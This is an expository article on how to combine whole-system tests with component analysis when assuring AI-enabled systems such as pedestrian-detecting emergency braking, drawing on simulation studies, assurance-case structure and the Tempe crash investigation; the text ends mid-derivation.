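# Combining whole-system tests with component analysis in the assurance of AI-enabled systems

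## What is being assured, and what the two kinds of evidence are

Assurance is the branch of systems engineering that deals with justified confidence. Before people depend on an aircraft, a medical device or a car's brakes, somebody has to give good grounds for believing that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define assurance for the US Department of Defense in much the same way, but add that the confidence covers only operation within a defined scope and must hold throughout the system's life.

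An AI-enabled system is a complete product or installation, including its sensors, conventional software, hardware and users, in which a learned model performs at least one function. Such a system can fail because the model makes an error, or because the parts interact badly even though each performs acceptably by its own measure. Engineers test the whole system mainly to find these interactions, and they analyse the model separately to bound its errors. A regulator can make little use of either result until someone has worked out how to combine them.

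### A car that brakes for pedestrians

One example is a car with an emergency braking function. A camera behind the windscreen produces ten images a second. A learned pedestrian detector turns each image into a list of boxes, one for each pedestrian it finds. The braking logic, which is conventional code, links the boxes from successive images into tracks, estimates distance and closing speed, and commands the brakes when a collision looks imminent. The driver may brake earlier than the function does, or may have come to rely on it and brake later than before.

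The AI component of this car is the detector, meaning the learned model alone, which receives images from the rest of the car and returns boxes through a defined interface. The driver's growing reliance is an example of an interaction risk, which arises from how components, users and surroundings affect one another and may not be visible in any of them alone. The car as a whole runs in a closed loop because its outputs change the inputs it receives next. When the brakes engage, the car slows and its nose dips, which changes the next camera image. A recorded video has no such loop because the next frame is the same whatever the detector outputs.

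Kapusta and colleagues, adapting a US military standard, define a hazard as a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. An example could be that the car is closing on a pedestrian and will not stop in time. This is a condition of the car, and the detector contributes to it by failing to report the pedestrian (a false negative). Reporting a pedestrian who does not exist (a false positive) contributes to a different hazard, a sudden stop in front of a following lorry. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) divides the failures of a learned sign detector in an aircraft's alerting function in the same way.

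The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the maker intends the system to work, such as dry city streets at up to 50 km/h. Keeping a system inside its domain is difficult. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a function that checks for daylight or fog may itself depend on a learned model, and will then make errors.

The operational profile adds how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Two cities can fall within the same domain and differ a good deal in profile. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, use the profile to write down the expected error of a classifier N:

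$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)] \cdot O_p(x)$$

Here f(x) is the correct answer for input x, O_p(x) is the probability that x comes up in use, and the indicator is 1 when the model errs and 0 when it does not. G is then the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a randomly chosen demand ends in failure. G can change greatly with the profile even when the model stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 20 at dusk. It misses 0.59% overall if a tenth of all encounters happen at dusk, and 2.55% if half do.

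A demand on the detector is a single image, while a demand on the car is an encounter with a pedestrian, which may last thirty images. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, adds that probability of failure on demand suits systems that respond to discrete events, such as an emergency shutdown, while engineers usually give a failure rate per unit of time for systems that run continuously. The braking function seems to need both measures, with missed pedestrians counted per encounter and false alarms per hour of driving.

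### What each kind of evidence can support

In a whole-system test, the detector runs inside the car or a simulation of it, and the testers judge what the car does. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), a typical small example, describes 33 staged threats, including pedestrians emerging from behind parked vehicles, and 3 harmless scenes. All were at low speed, with the threats at 20 to 30 km/h. Such results support a claim about the car in those situations. Three harmless scenes provide very little evidence for any claim about unnecessary braking, and the staged threats provide no direct evidence about braking at 50 km/h.

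Testers also need to choose carefully what to count. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a simulation study over 155 routes, counts missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions. It excludes from the preventable collisions all side and rear impacts, and any collision where the need to brake arose less than v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the car's speed in metres per second and 6 m/s² is the assumed deceleration. At 30 km/h this is about 1.8 seconds. Without some such rule, testers would count collisions that no braking could have avoided as failures of the braking function.

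In component analysis, the engineer takes the detector out of the car and studies it alone. The engineer may run it on labelled recordings, estimate its error rate statistically, or try to prove mathematically that small changes to an image cannot change the output. These methods relate the detector's outputs to its inputs, using measures such as the share of pedestrians found or the error in their positions, and they support a claim about the model on a stated range or distribution of inputs. The great advantage is volume, because a team can run a detector on a hundred thousand images in the time it takes to stage a handful of scenes on a track.

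Much of the literature calls this offline testing. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, contrast it with online testing, where the network runs in a closed loop with its environment. "Open-loop evaluation" means roughly the same as offline testing. Its main weakness, according to *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020), is that the usual error measures give a pedestrian stepping into the road just ahead the same weight as a distant object.

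### An accurate detector in a car that brakes late

Suppose the detector misses 50 of 10,000 pedestrian images, a success rate of 99.5%. That rate is the same whether the misses are spread over 50 encounters or occur in ten runs of five. If they are spread out, the braking logic can keep tracking each pedestrian through the gap, with little consequence. With ten runs of five, there are ten encounters in which the detector loses the pedestrian for about half a second.

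In the car-following runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a controller that lost track of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. For scale, a car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 km/h stops in about 5.8 metres, and a 0.6-second delay adds another 5 metres.

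Braking can be late even when the object does not disappear. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a simulated scene in which a sudden jump in the estimated distance reset the obstacle's track, so braking started only about half a second before impact. The effect also occurs outside emergency braking. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two driving models with similar average prediction error, one of which crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The model that crashed had made a large, brief steering error in a turn, which barely changed its average error over the whole recording.

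### A poor detector whose errors do no harm

Now suppose a detector misses half of all pedestrians beyond 40 metres. It would do badly on a benchmark. But at 50 km/h the car needs about 16 metres to stop, or about 22 with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, so the distant misses don't affect whether it stops in time, provided the detector is reliable closer in. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a missed vehicle may be hazardous close to the car but benign at a distance.

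Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured how often other parts of a driving system prevent such errors from causing a failure. They recorded what share of errors in one module of Pylot, a modular driving system, led the whole system to fail. For perception errors, the share was 3% at the smallest of three error sizes and 19% at the largest. For errors in predicting where other road users would go, it was about 1% at 0.1 metres and 45% at 1 metre, the largest size.

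The car can therefore tolerate some missed detections, but this tolerance depends on the surrounding system and the operating domain, so an engineer cannot credit it to the detector. If the speed limit rises to 90 km/h, the same car needs more than 60 metres to stop, and misses that were harmless at the lower speed become dangerous.

Tolerating detector errors can also delay braking. Braking logic often waits for several consecutive detections before it acts, which filters out false positives. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) uses checks of this kind to keep false alarms low, so it may brake for a pedestrian only when the gap is already small. In simulation, its method missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts with a vehicle ahead. In the crossing trials, it commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable cases, or about three quarters.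 Studying the detector alone would not reveal a delay of this kind, because the braking logic causes it.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found mismatches in both directions on a full-size Volkswagen Passat. They applied 72 distortions (fog, glare, noise and so on) to camera images and laser-scanner data, first on recordings, then with the recordings replayed on the car's computers, and finally on live sensor data while the car drove on a public street. Some distortions that looked mild on the recordings led to lane departures or collisions on the road. Others that badly degraded the model's output had little visible effect on the driving. The street was only 450 metres long and had no intersections, so the study shows that such mismatches occur but not how common they are.

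Ul Haq and colleagues got a partly different result. They also found that offline tests missed many safety violations that online tests exposed, but in their experiments large offline errors always led to severe violations. The difference may depend on how much processing happens between the network's output and the wheels. When the output is itself the steering command, no tracking or braking logic can absorb a large error.

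### The assurance case

Engineers bring evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as acceptable safety in a stated use. It has claims, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence bears out the claims. The usual diagram follows Goal Structuring Notation, a tree with the main claim at the top. A claim appears as a goal, the method of breaking it into smaller claims as a strategy, and an item of evidence as a solution. Context and assumption nodes hang off the side and record what the argument takes as given. A fragment for the braking car might read:

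- Goal: in an encounter with a pedestrian within the operating domain, the car hits the pedestrian with probability at most 2 in 1,000.
  - Context: dry city streets, up to 50 km/h.
  - Assumption: the camera and the brakes work as designed.
  - Strategy: separate encounters with a long detection gap from encounters without one.
    - Goal: the detector loses a pedestrian within stopping range for 0.4 seconds or more in at most 1 encounter in 1,000. Solution: component tests on recorded encounters.
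    - Goal: when there is no such gap, the car hits the pedestrian in at most 1 encounter in 1,000. Solution: whole-system tests on a track and in simulation.

Write L for the event of a long gap. The step from the two lower goals to the top one is then a piece of elementary probability:

$$P(\text{hit}) \le P(L) + P(\text{hit} \mid \text{no } L)$$

The inequality assumes the worst case, in which every long gap ends in a collision. It is deductive, so if both lower goals are true, the top goal must be true. The steps from test results to the lower goals are inductive. If 3,000 encounters drawn at random from the operational profile contain no long gap, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the rate of long gaps is below 1 in 1,000. That conclusion can still be wrong by chance, and the inference is invalid if the team recorded only on sunny days.

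Salay and colleagues follow a suggestion by the computer scientist John Rushby that the inner steps of a safety case should be deductive, with inductive reasoning only at the leaves, where claims meet evidence. A reviewer can then check the logic and judge the tests separately. Salay and colleagues object that earlier safety cases tend to lack these inner steps, and cite a template by Bloomfield and colleagues. Its sample claims include at most 89 crashes per million miles for the vehicle and correct identification of traffic lights in 87% of images for the detector, but it has no argument leading from the detector claim to the vehicle claim. Salay and colleagues call this missing part the linking argument, which shows why a stated component performance is enough for a stated system-level claim.

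### The two-step proposal

Bensalem and colleagues propose starting with system-level analysis and testing, which covers the integrated system and the interactions among its components. They would then analyze the AI component in detail, without considering its effect on the rest of the system.

They do not stop at the component because, as the braking car illustrates, an analysis of the model alone may overlook risks that arise between components. Zhao, one of the co-authors, later said more bluntly that safety is a property of systems and not of components. This touches on a wider dispute over whether engineers should aim at "safe AI" or at the safe use of AI. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about robustness, based partly on input from practitioners, one of whom said that failures are "rarely isolated to the model".

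System tests are not enough, for several reasons. Bensalem and colleagues want statistical guarantees about the whole system, and they expect to build these from guarantees about its parts. They also warn that a simulated scene may be photo-realistic without being real. Wang and colleagues give a more concrete reason. They ran two existing tools that search for crashes in simulation, for six hours each, and sorted the resulting failures by cause. They reported that only 15 of 363 failures came from perception errors alone, and that 237 did not trace to any single module. A team that relied on such a search would have tested the whole system heavily but learned little about its detector.

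Bensalem and colleagues set the problem out in a picture of five levels, with one route down and another up. Their text discusses four of them:

- At the system level, engineers state requirements on behaviour over time, for instance that the car always stops for a pedestrian in its path.
- At the component level they consider the model together with a runtime monitor, a check during operation that can reject a doubtful output.
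- The model level concerns the error rate over all the inputs that may come next.
- At the instance level the subject is a single input, and whether small changes to it would alter the output.

The guarantee they seek at each level has the form P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, meaning that the error is at most a small number ε, with confidence greater than 1 − δ. They concede that this is weaker than a proof that failures never occur, which they consider unattainable in an open environment.

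Two questions connect the system and component levels. The first is how a measure for the system breaks down into measures for the component. For the car, this means deriving a permitted rate of long detection gaps from the requirement "hits a pedestrian in at most 2 encounters in 1,000". The second is whether guarantees about the component carry over to the system, and how they combine. The answer depends partly on whether failures coincide. If perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere, Bensalem and colleagues think an overall error rate for the model is enough. If they are correlated, the analysis has to work with individual inputs. For example, low sun can blind the camera and the driver at the same time, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate how often both fail.

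The downward question also means that the phrase "without regard to its effect" can't be taken too literally. An engineer can run the detector without the car, but needs the braking logic and the speed limit to decide to count gaps of 0.4 seconds within stopping range and ignore misses at 60 metres. A component analysis that ignored the system when deciding what to count would precisely measure the wrong quantity.

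Bensalem and colleagues offer a research programme more than a finished method. Even within the component level, they leave to future work how to derive a single guarantee from the monitor's separate ones. An earlier framework, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), had already begun to break system-level safety targets down into component requirements. In 2025 Zhao still listed both the downward and the upward question as open. He expected engineers to model the connection case by case, because it depends on how the learned model interacts with the other software and hardware and on the safeguards around it.

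## Whole-system tests and the interaction failures they find

To test a whole system, engineers have to put it into dangerous situations many times without hurting anyone. Most teams therefore begin with scenario-based testing, in which an engineer describes a traffic situation with a few numbers, runs the system through it in a simulator, and checks the result against a requirement.

### One scenario, step by step

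In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians. PeVi covers a rectangle in front of the car, called the acute warning area, whose size depends on the car's speed and the shape of the road. It shows a warning when it recognises a pedestrian in or near the rectangle, but does not brake.

The team chose one situation, a car on an otherwise empty, straight urban street with one pedestrian crossing from the right, and kept the road and background constant. The tests varied five numbers: the car's speed (1 to 25 m/s), the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting point (20 to 85 metres ahead and 2 to 15 metres to the side), and the pedestrian's direction and speed. Any five values within the limits make one test. Running more tests cannot reveal failures outside the chosen situation and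 limits, such as those involving a crowd or a parked van.

The simulator then plays the situation forward in small time steps. For the braking car, the detector and the braking logic would process each simulated image. A model of the vehicle would then calculate the new speed and position, and the simulator would use these to draw the next image, which closes the loop. With PeVi the loop stays partly open, because a warning affects the car only if a driver reacts to it, and the simulated car drove on.

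Someone usually has to make the requirement precise before a test run can be scored. The carmakers who ordered PeVi wanted it to detect pedestrians when there was a risk of collision and the pedestrian was close, but did not specify how much risk or how close. Borg and colleagues call a scenario critical if the car hits the pedestrian, comes within 1 metre, or reaches a time to collision of 0.5 seconds or less. Time to collision is how long the two would take to meet if both kept their current velocities. A critical scenario in which PeVi fails to detect the pedestrian counts as a safety violation.

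This definition is lenient because a detection just before impact counts the same as one three seconds earlier. In 171 of the 400 scenarios that the team generated with the simulator PreScan, PeVi detected the pedestrian and so met its requirement, yet the simulated car hit the pedestrian in every one of them. The team points out that the time between detection and collision matters because the driver needs time to react. For the braking car, a requirement on what the car does, such as its speed on impact, would avoid this problem.

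Engineers often use search-based testing, which treats finding failures as an optimisation problem, because drawing the five numbers at random would waste most runs on pedestrians who are nowhere near the car. Borg and colleagues scored each run by the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, the smallest distance between warning area and pedestrian, and the smallest time to collision. A genetic algorithm kept ten tests at a time, combined and perturbed them, and favoured those that no other test beat on all three scores. Forty 150-minute searches produced the 400 PreScan scenarios. All 400 were critical, and 229 were safety violations.

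Because the algorithm was looking for failures, the 229 do not imply a failure rate of 57% in operation. Estimating that rate requires tests drawn from the operational profile, and a very large number of them if failures are rare. Research has still concentrated on searching for failures. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at one car company for their hardest testing questions, then looked for studies that addressed the top two. Of the 17 studies they selected, 16 generate critical scenarios. Only one addressed how to argue that testing is complete, although the practitioners had rated that question, as applied to cars driven by a single learned model, joint highest at 4.40 out of 5.

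Finally, the team repeats some cases physically. It can run only a few, so it has to choose which. Repeating the simulated failures shows whether they are real, but it cannot uncover failures that the simulator missed. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, tried a way of choosing which simulated passes to repeat. They drove a 1:16-scale model car around an 11-metre track, and a simulated copy of the car around a simulated copy of the track, while distorting the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and fog. The simulated car completed its lap without leaving the road in 86 settings, but the physical car left the road in 25 of these.

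They then selected the settings in which the steering network had been most uncertain during simulation. They estimated uncertainty by running the network repeatedly on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much its answers varied. Physical tests of the more uncertain half of the settings would have exposed 21 of the 25 failures. That is a good result for half the track time, but the four failures it missed were all severe ones, in which the car could not get back to the track.

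### How acceptable parts combine into a failure

Interaction risks take several forms, and a single accident can involve more than one.

Small errors can accumulate. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a simulated drive in which a steering network was never wrong by more than 1° on any image, and the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Simple geometry shows how this can happen. If a car with wheelbase L travels at speed v with a constant steering error δ (in radians), then after a short time t it is off its line by roughly

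$$y \approx \frac{v^2 \, \delta \, t^2}{2L}$$

At 30 km/h, a constant steering error of 1° takes a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase 1.5 metres off its line in about 2.6 seconds. A real network keeps receiving new images and may steer back, so the drift becomes dangerous only if the errors stay mostly in one direction or the corrections are too weak.

A steering network's corrections may well be weak once the car has drifted, because the system's own actions change its inputs. When the network turns the car, the camera turns too, so the next image shows the road from a slightly different angle. These networks learn by imitating human drivers, who mostly keep to the middle. Stocco and colleagues deliberately stayed close to the centre line when they recorded their training laps. After the car drifts, the camera captures views that were rare in training, and the next steering error may be larger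 than the last. A test on recorded video is unlikely to expose this, because the human driver who made the recording did not drift.

Delay is a separate problem, since an accurate output can still arrive too late. Each part of the braking car might meet its own time limit, say 0.1 seconds for the camera, 0.1 for the detector and 0.2 for the brakes. Together they take 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 5.6 metres. In steering, delay also causes over-correction, because each command suits a position the car has already left. In a study by Stocco and colleagues, a scale car took sharper turns and corrected itself more often than its simulated copy. They suggest that one possible explanation is the lag between the network's prediction and the car's mechanical response, which their simulator lacked.

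Failures can also share a cause. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both detectors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. But suppose all the misses happen at dusk, which accounts for a tenth of encounters. Each detector then misses 1 pedestrian in 10 at dusk. Even if the dusk misses are otherwise unrelated, both detectors miss the same pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters overall, ten times as often. Using different kinds of sensor helps to some extent. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that laser scanners cope better than cameras with shadows and bright sunlight. Heavy snow might still degrade both kinds of sensor.

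One component may hide another's errors. In PeVi, a sensor component first locates objects in or near the warning area, and the vision component then examines those positions to decide whether each object is a pedestrian. If the sensor misses someone, the vision component has nothing to examine. A weakness in recognizing pedestrians in dark clothing, for example, could stay hidden as long as the sensor tends to miss the same people, and appear only after the supplier fits a better sensor. A component can also amplify an error, as in the crash described below, where a wrong label on one object caused the next component to discard good information about it.

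Human reliance is the hardest of these risks to test for, because it takes time to develop. People who supervise a system that nearly always works tend to stop watching it. Volunteers who know they are being studied during a half-hour session in a driving simulator will probably stay more alert than people who do the same job every night.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

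According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. At that speed, it was more than 100 metres from her and could have stopped in about 34 metres by braking at 6 m/s². The system did well on the simplest component measure, which is whether the sensors found an object.

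The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and as a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A few seconds of her steady movement across the road would have been enough to predict that she was about to enter the car's lane, but the software kept losing this history and never predicted her path correctly. A wrong label that stayed the same need not have mattered much, since a car should not drive into a cyclist either.

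The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Its designers had added a one-second pause before emergency manoeuvres to limit the harm from false alarms. They had also ruled out emergency braking when it could only soften a crash, not prevent it, and left such cases to the operator. That second decision probably made a large difference. If the car was doing about 40 mph at that point, immediate braking at 6 m/s² would have brought the impact speed below 20 mph. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed on the approach only because its planned route turned right at the next junction.

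The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named this operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings it had of operators at work.

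The Volvo also had factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Uber's system relied on the operator to handle the emergency, while the operator was relying on Uber's system. Each arrangement had some rationale on its own. Two systems that can both command the brakes may well interfere with each other, and a test car that brakes hard for phantom obstacles endangers the traffic behind it.

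A scenario-based test could very likely have found the software part of this failure in advance. A simulated pedestrian who walks a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road in front of a car doing 45 mph is easy to set up. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, though this is the company's own claim. But somebody has to think of the scenario, and a team whose design didn't account for jaywalkers may well have left them out of its tests too. Local data would have helped. When the city counted traffic on that 500-foot stretch a few months later, it recorded 66 pedestrians in 24 hours, on a road with no sidewalk. A nearby concert probably inflated the figure, but people on foot were clearly part of the operational profile. The operator's inattention would have been much harder to find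 in simulation, and Uber's own recordings were a better source for that.

### Do component scores predict system failures?

A team could skip most of the expensive whole-system tests if a detector's or steering network's score on recorded images predicted how the car would behave. Ul Haq and colleagues examined whether it does for three publicly available steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which take images from a front camera and return a steering angle.

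They generated 90 scenarios in PreScan, with varying roads, traffic and weather, and tested each network on each scenario both offline and online. Offline, the network received a fixed sequence of simulated images, and they computed its mean absolute error, the average difference between its steering angle and the correct one. Online, the network steered the simulated car, and they recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. They counted an average error of 2.5° or more as unacceptable offline, and a distance of about 1 metre or more as a safety violation online.

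| Network | Violations online (of 90) | Of these, acceptable offline | Unacceptable offline (of 90) | Of these, violations online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

Offline testing missed 150 of the 224 violations, or about two thirds. But 74 of the 76 runs with a large offline error also violated the safety requirement. The two exceptions were close to the threshold, and Ul Haq and colleagues attributed both to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough. This explains why they could write that large offline errors "always" led to severe violations.

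That finding is less impressive because these networks failed most of the time anyway. Of all 270 runs, 83% ended in a violation, compared with 97% of runs after a bad offline score and 77% after a good one. The offline score is therefore somewhat informative, but a team that relied on a good score would still have been wrong about three times in four. The rank correlation between the two measures (1 if they put the scenarios in the same order, 0 if there is no relation) was below 0.5 for all three networks.

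Ul Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5° threshold from the error that would move a car 1 metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This seems to treat the error as a fixed heading, so that the car leaves its lane in a straight line. If the steering itself stays wrong by 2.5°, the car follows a curve and, by the formula given earlier, ends up about 4 metres off its line in the same time. A stricter threshold would have caught more violations offline, but Ul Haq and colleagues report that although halving it changed the counts, the two kinds of test still disagreed in many scenarios.

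Their 2019 study, which tested only Autumn and Chauffeur in 50 scenarios, gave milder results. Offline testing missed 22 of Autumn's 46 violations and 17 of Chauffeur's 41, and every large offline error coincided with a violation. Chauffeur's share of missed violations rose from 41% in this study to 79% in the later one, even though the same group ran both with the same simulator and thresholds. The difference presumably comes from the choice of scenarios, so none of these percentages should be applied to another system.

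A partial relation between offline and online results would still save money if engineers knew when to trust it. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for rules of the form "on straight roads, offline and online results agree", using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. The best rule for agreement held only about 71% of the time. A rule for disagreement, that Autumn's offline and online results differ on curved roads, held in about 95% of cases. Neither rule held for the other networks, so a team would have to repeat the search for every new network.

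Stocco and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared simulation with a physical car. The distributions of the networks' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two settings, but the distributions of the car's position in its lane differed. They note that someone who looked only at steering angles would have wrongly concluded that simulator results carry over well.

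*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, however, showed that offline scores follow driving quality much more closely when engineers choose the recordings and the error measure with care. The experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest a stronger relation between component and system performance, since larger component errors caused system failures more often. The weak correlations therefore seem to result partly from the use of average steering error, which ignores the timing and direction of each error.

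For steering networks like these, it is sensible to use the offline score only for rejection. A large error is enough to reject a network without spending 20 or 30 minutes simulating each scenario, but a network with a small error still needs to be simulated.

### When simulators disagree

Most of these system-level results come from simulators, and different simulators often give contradictory results. Borg and colleagues took the scenarios they had found in PreScan and reran them in Pro-SiVIC, another commercial simulator, using the same PeVi software and as similar a scene as they could make. Only 78 of the 229 safety violations found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Agreement was much better in the other direction, where 212 of the 236 violations found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan.

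Most of the violations were lost because the simulators moved the car and pedestrian differently, given the same starting speeds and positions. In 106 of the 151 cases, the two no longer came close enough for the scenario to count as critical. In the other 45, PeVi's detection changed. Of the three scores, the distance between the pedestrian and the warning area was fairly stable between simulators, while time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half of the scenarios moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan. Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator and judging tests by quantities that depend less on a simulator's internals.

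Even in a single simulator, a test may pass on one run and fail on another with identical inputs, for instance because of timing between the simulator and the software under test. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe earlier work on these flaky tests. They also show that one lane-keeping model, on the same 70-metre road, stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others.

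One remedy is to run each candidate scenario in two simulators during the search and favour those on which both agree. When the search used one simulator, an average of 47% of the failures it found also occurred in the others. The combined search raised this to 70%. Running separate searches and merging the results gave 65%, so most of the gain comes simply from using a second simulator.

A failure is more credible when it appears in two simulators, since two different programs are less likely to share a bug. But both simulators can omit the same real-world effect, and the system may then pass in both when it would fail in reality. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real, because that simulator may have the better camera model. A team can reasonably debug the shared failures first, but the others remain unresolved for a safety claim until somebody has explained them.

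Physical tests give some idea of how far simulators can mislead. Stocco and colleagues compared 285 combinations of network, image distortion and strength, and found equally severe outcomes in simulation and on the track in 165. The physical car did worse in 76 and the simulated car in 44. With adversarial images, which an attacker computes to make the network err, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 settings and the physical car in none, perhaps because the noise in real images disrupts a finely tuned attack. Because simulated results can be either better or worse than physical ones, a team cannot correct for its simulator by adding a fixed safety margin.

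These figures come from a toy-sized car driving at 5 km/h on one track without traffic. The networks also differed slightly between the two settings, because the team trained one version on simulated images and another on real ones. That difference, rather than the simulator, may explain some of the gap. But practitioners do take the problem seriously. Among the 12 questions in the review by Song and colleagues, the credibility of simulation scored 4.20 out of 5, and only the two questions the review then focused on scored higher.

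### From a failed test to its cause

A failed whole-system test often doesn't show what went wrong. Borg and colleagues point out that a failure in their set-up could come from the simulator, another supplier's model of the sensor or camera, or physical limits that no software could overcome, rather than from PeVi.

They also tried to diagnose the failures by fitting decision trees, which look for simple conditions that separate failed tests from passed ones. For PreScan, the tree singled out car speeds above 68 km/h. For Pro-SiVIC, it singled out the direction in which the pedestrian walked, combined with walking speed. An engineer with only one simulator would have looked for a different fault depending on which one it was. The one clear pattern in both sets of results was that every generated scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more ended in a violation.

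The usual engineering answer is incremental integration, which means adding real parts one at a time and repeating the tests after each addition. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office divides the testing of AI-enabled systems into four areas that suit such a sequence: the model, its integration into the system, its integration with human users, and operational testing under realistic conditions. With the detector's own tests done, the rest of the sequence for the braking car might look like this:

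- Run the braking logic in simulation with a perfect detector, by passing it the simulator's own list of pedestrians. Any collision at this stage has nothing to do with the AI component.
- Replace the perfect detector with the real one, still on simulated images.
- Move the software to the car's own computer, so that real processing delays count.
- Drive the car on a track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.
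- Let ordinary drivers use the car for long enough that they begin to rely on it.

If a scenario passes at one stage and fails at the next, the newly added part is involved, but it may only have exposed a weakness in an older part. Suppose the real detector loses a pedestrian for 0.4 seconds, and the tracker starts over after any gap that long. The collision appears when the real detector replaces the perfect one. The team can prevent it by restoring the perfect detector, or by keeping the real one and making the tracker wait 0.8 seconds before starting over. Because both changes work, the tests alone cannot show which part is at fault. The team has to choose which part to change, then check that the change causes no new failures. For instance, a tracker that waits longer may make the vehicle brake for pedestrians who have already left the road.

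These tests require a system with parts that can be swapped. Tang and colleagues describe the usual design as four modules (sensing, perception, planning and control), but note that some cars use an end-to-end design, in which one learned model does the work of the last three. That model may not produce a list of pedestrians, in which case testers have no list to replace with a perfect one. The other question that practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues rated highest was how this choice of architecture should change testing. Engineers testing an end-to-end car in stages can still swap the sensors, the vehicle and the driver, but have to treat everything between the camera and the steering command as a single part.

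## Analysing the AI component on its own

When engineers analyse the pedestrian detector separately from the car, they mostly want to know how often it will be wrong in use. This error rate is G, defined earlier as the sum of the operational-profile probabilities of all inputs on which the model errs.

G measures how often the detector receives an image on which it fails. This can be given as a probability because the next image is random, even though a trained detector normally returns the same boxes every time it receives the same image. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) notes that existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software because software fails systematically, not randomly.

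Bensalem and colleagues split G into three parts. The first is how far the trained network falls short of the best network with the same architecture, and the second is how far that best network falls short of the best possible classifier. The third comes from inputs whose correct answer is uncertain, such as a blurred figure that one person labels a pedestrian and another a signpost. Better training can reduce the first part and a better architecture the second, but only better data can reduce the third.

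Bensalem and colleagues treat G as equivalent to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electronic systems. For the system as a whole, this holds only if each input is one demand and every wrong answer makes the system fail. Suppose instead that the rest of the system turns an error on input x into a failure with probability h(x). The probability that the model causes a system failure is then

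$$\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)] \cdot h(x) \cdot O_p(x)$$

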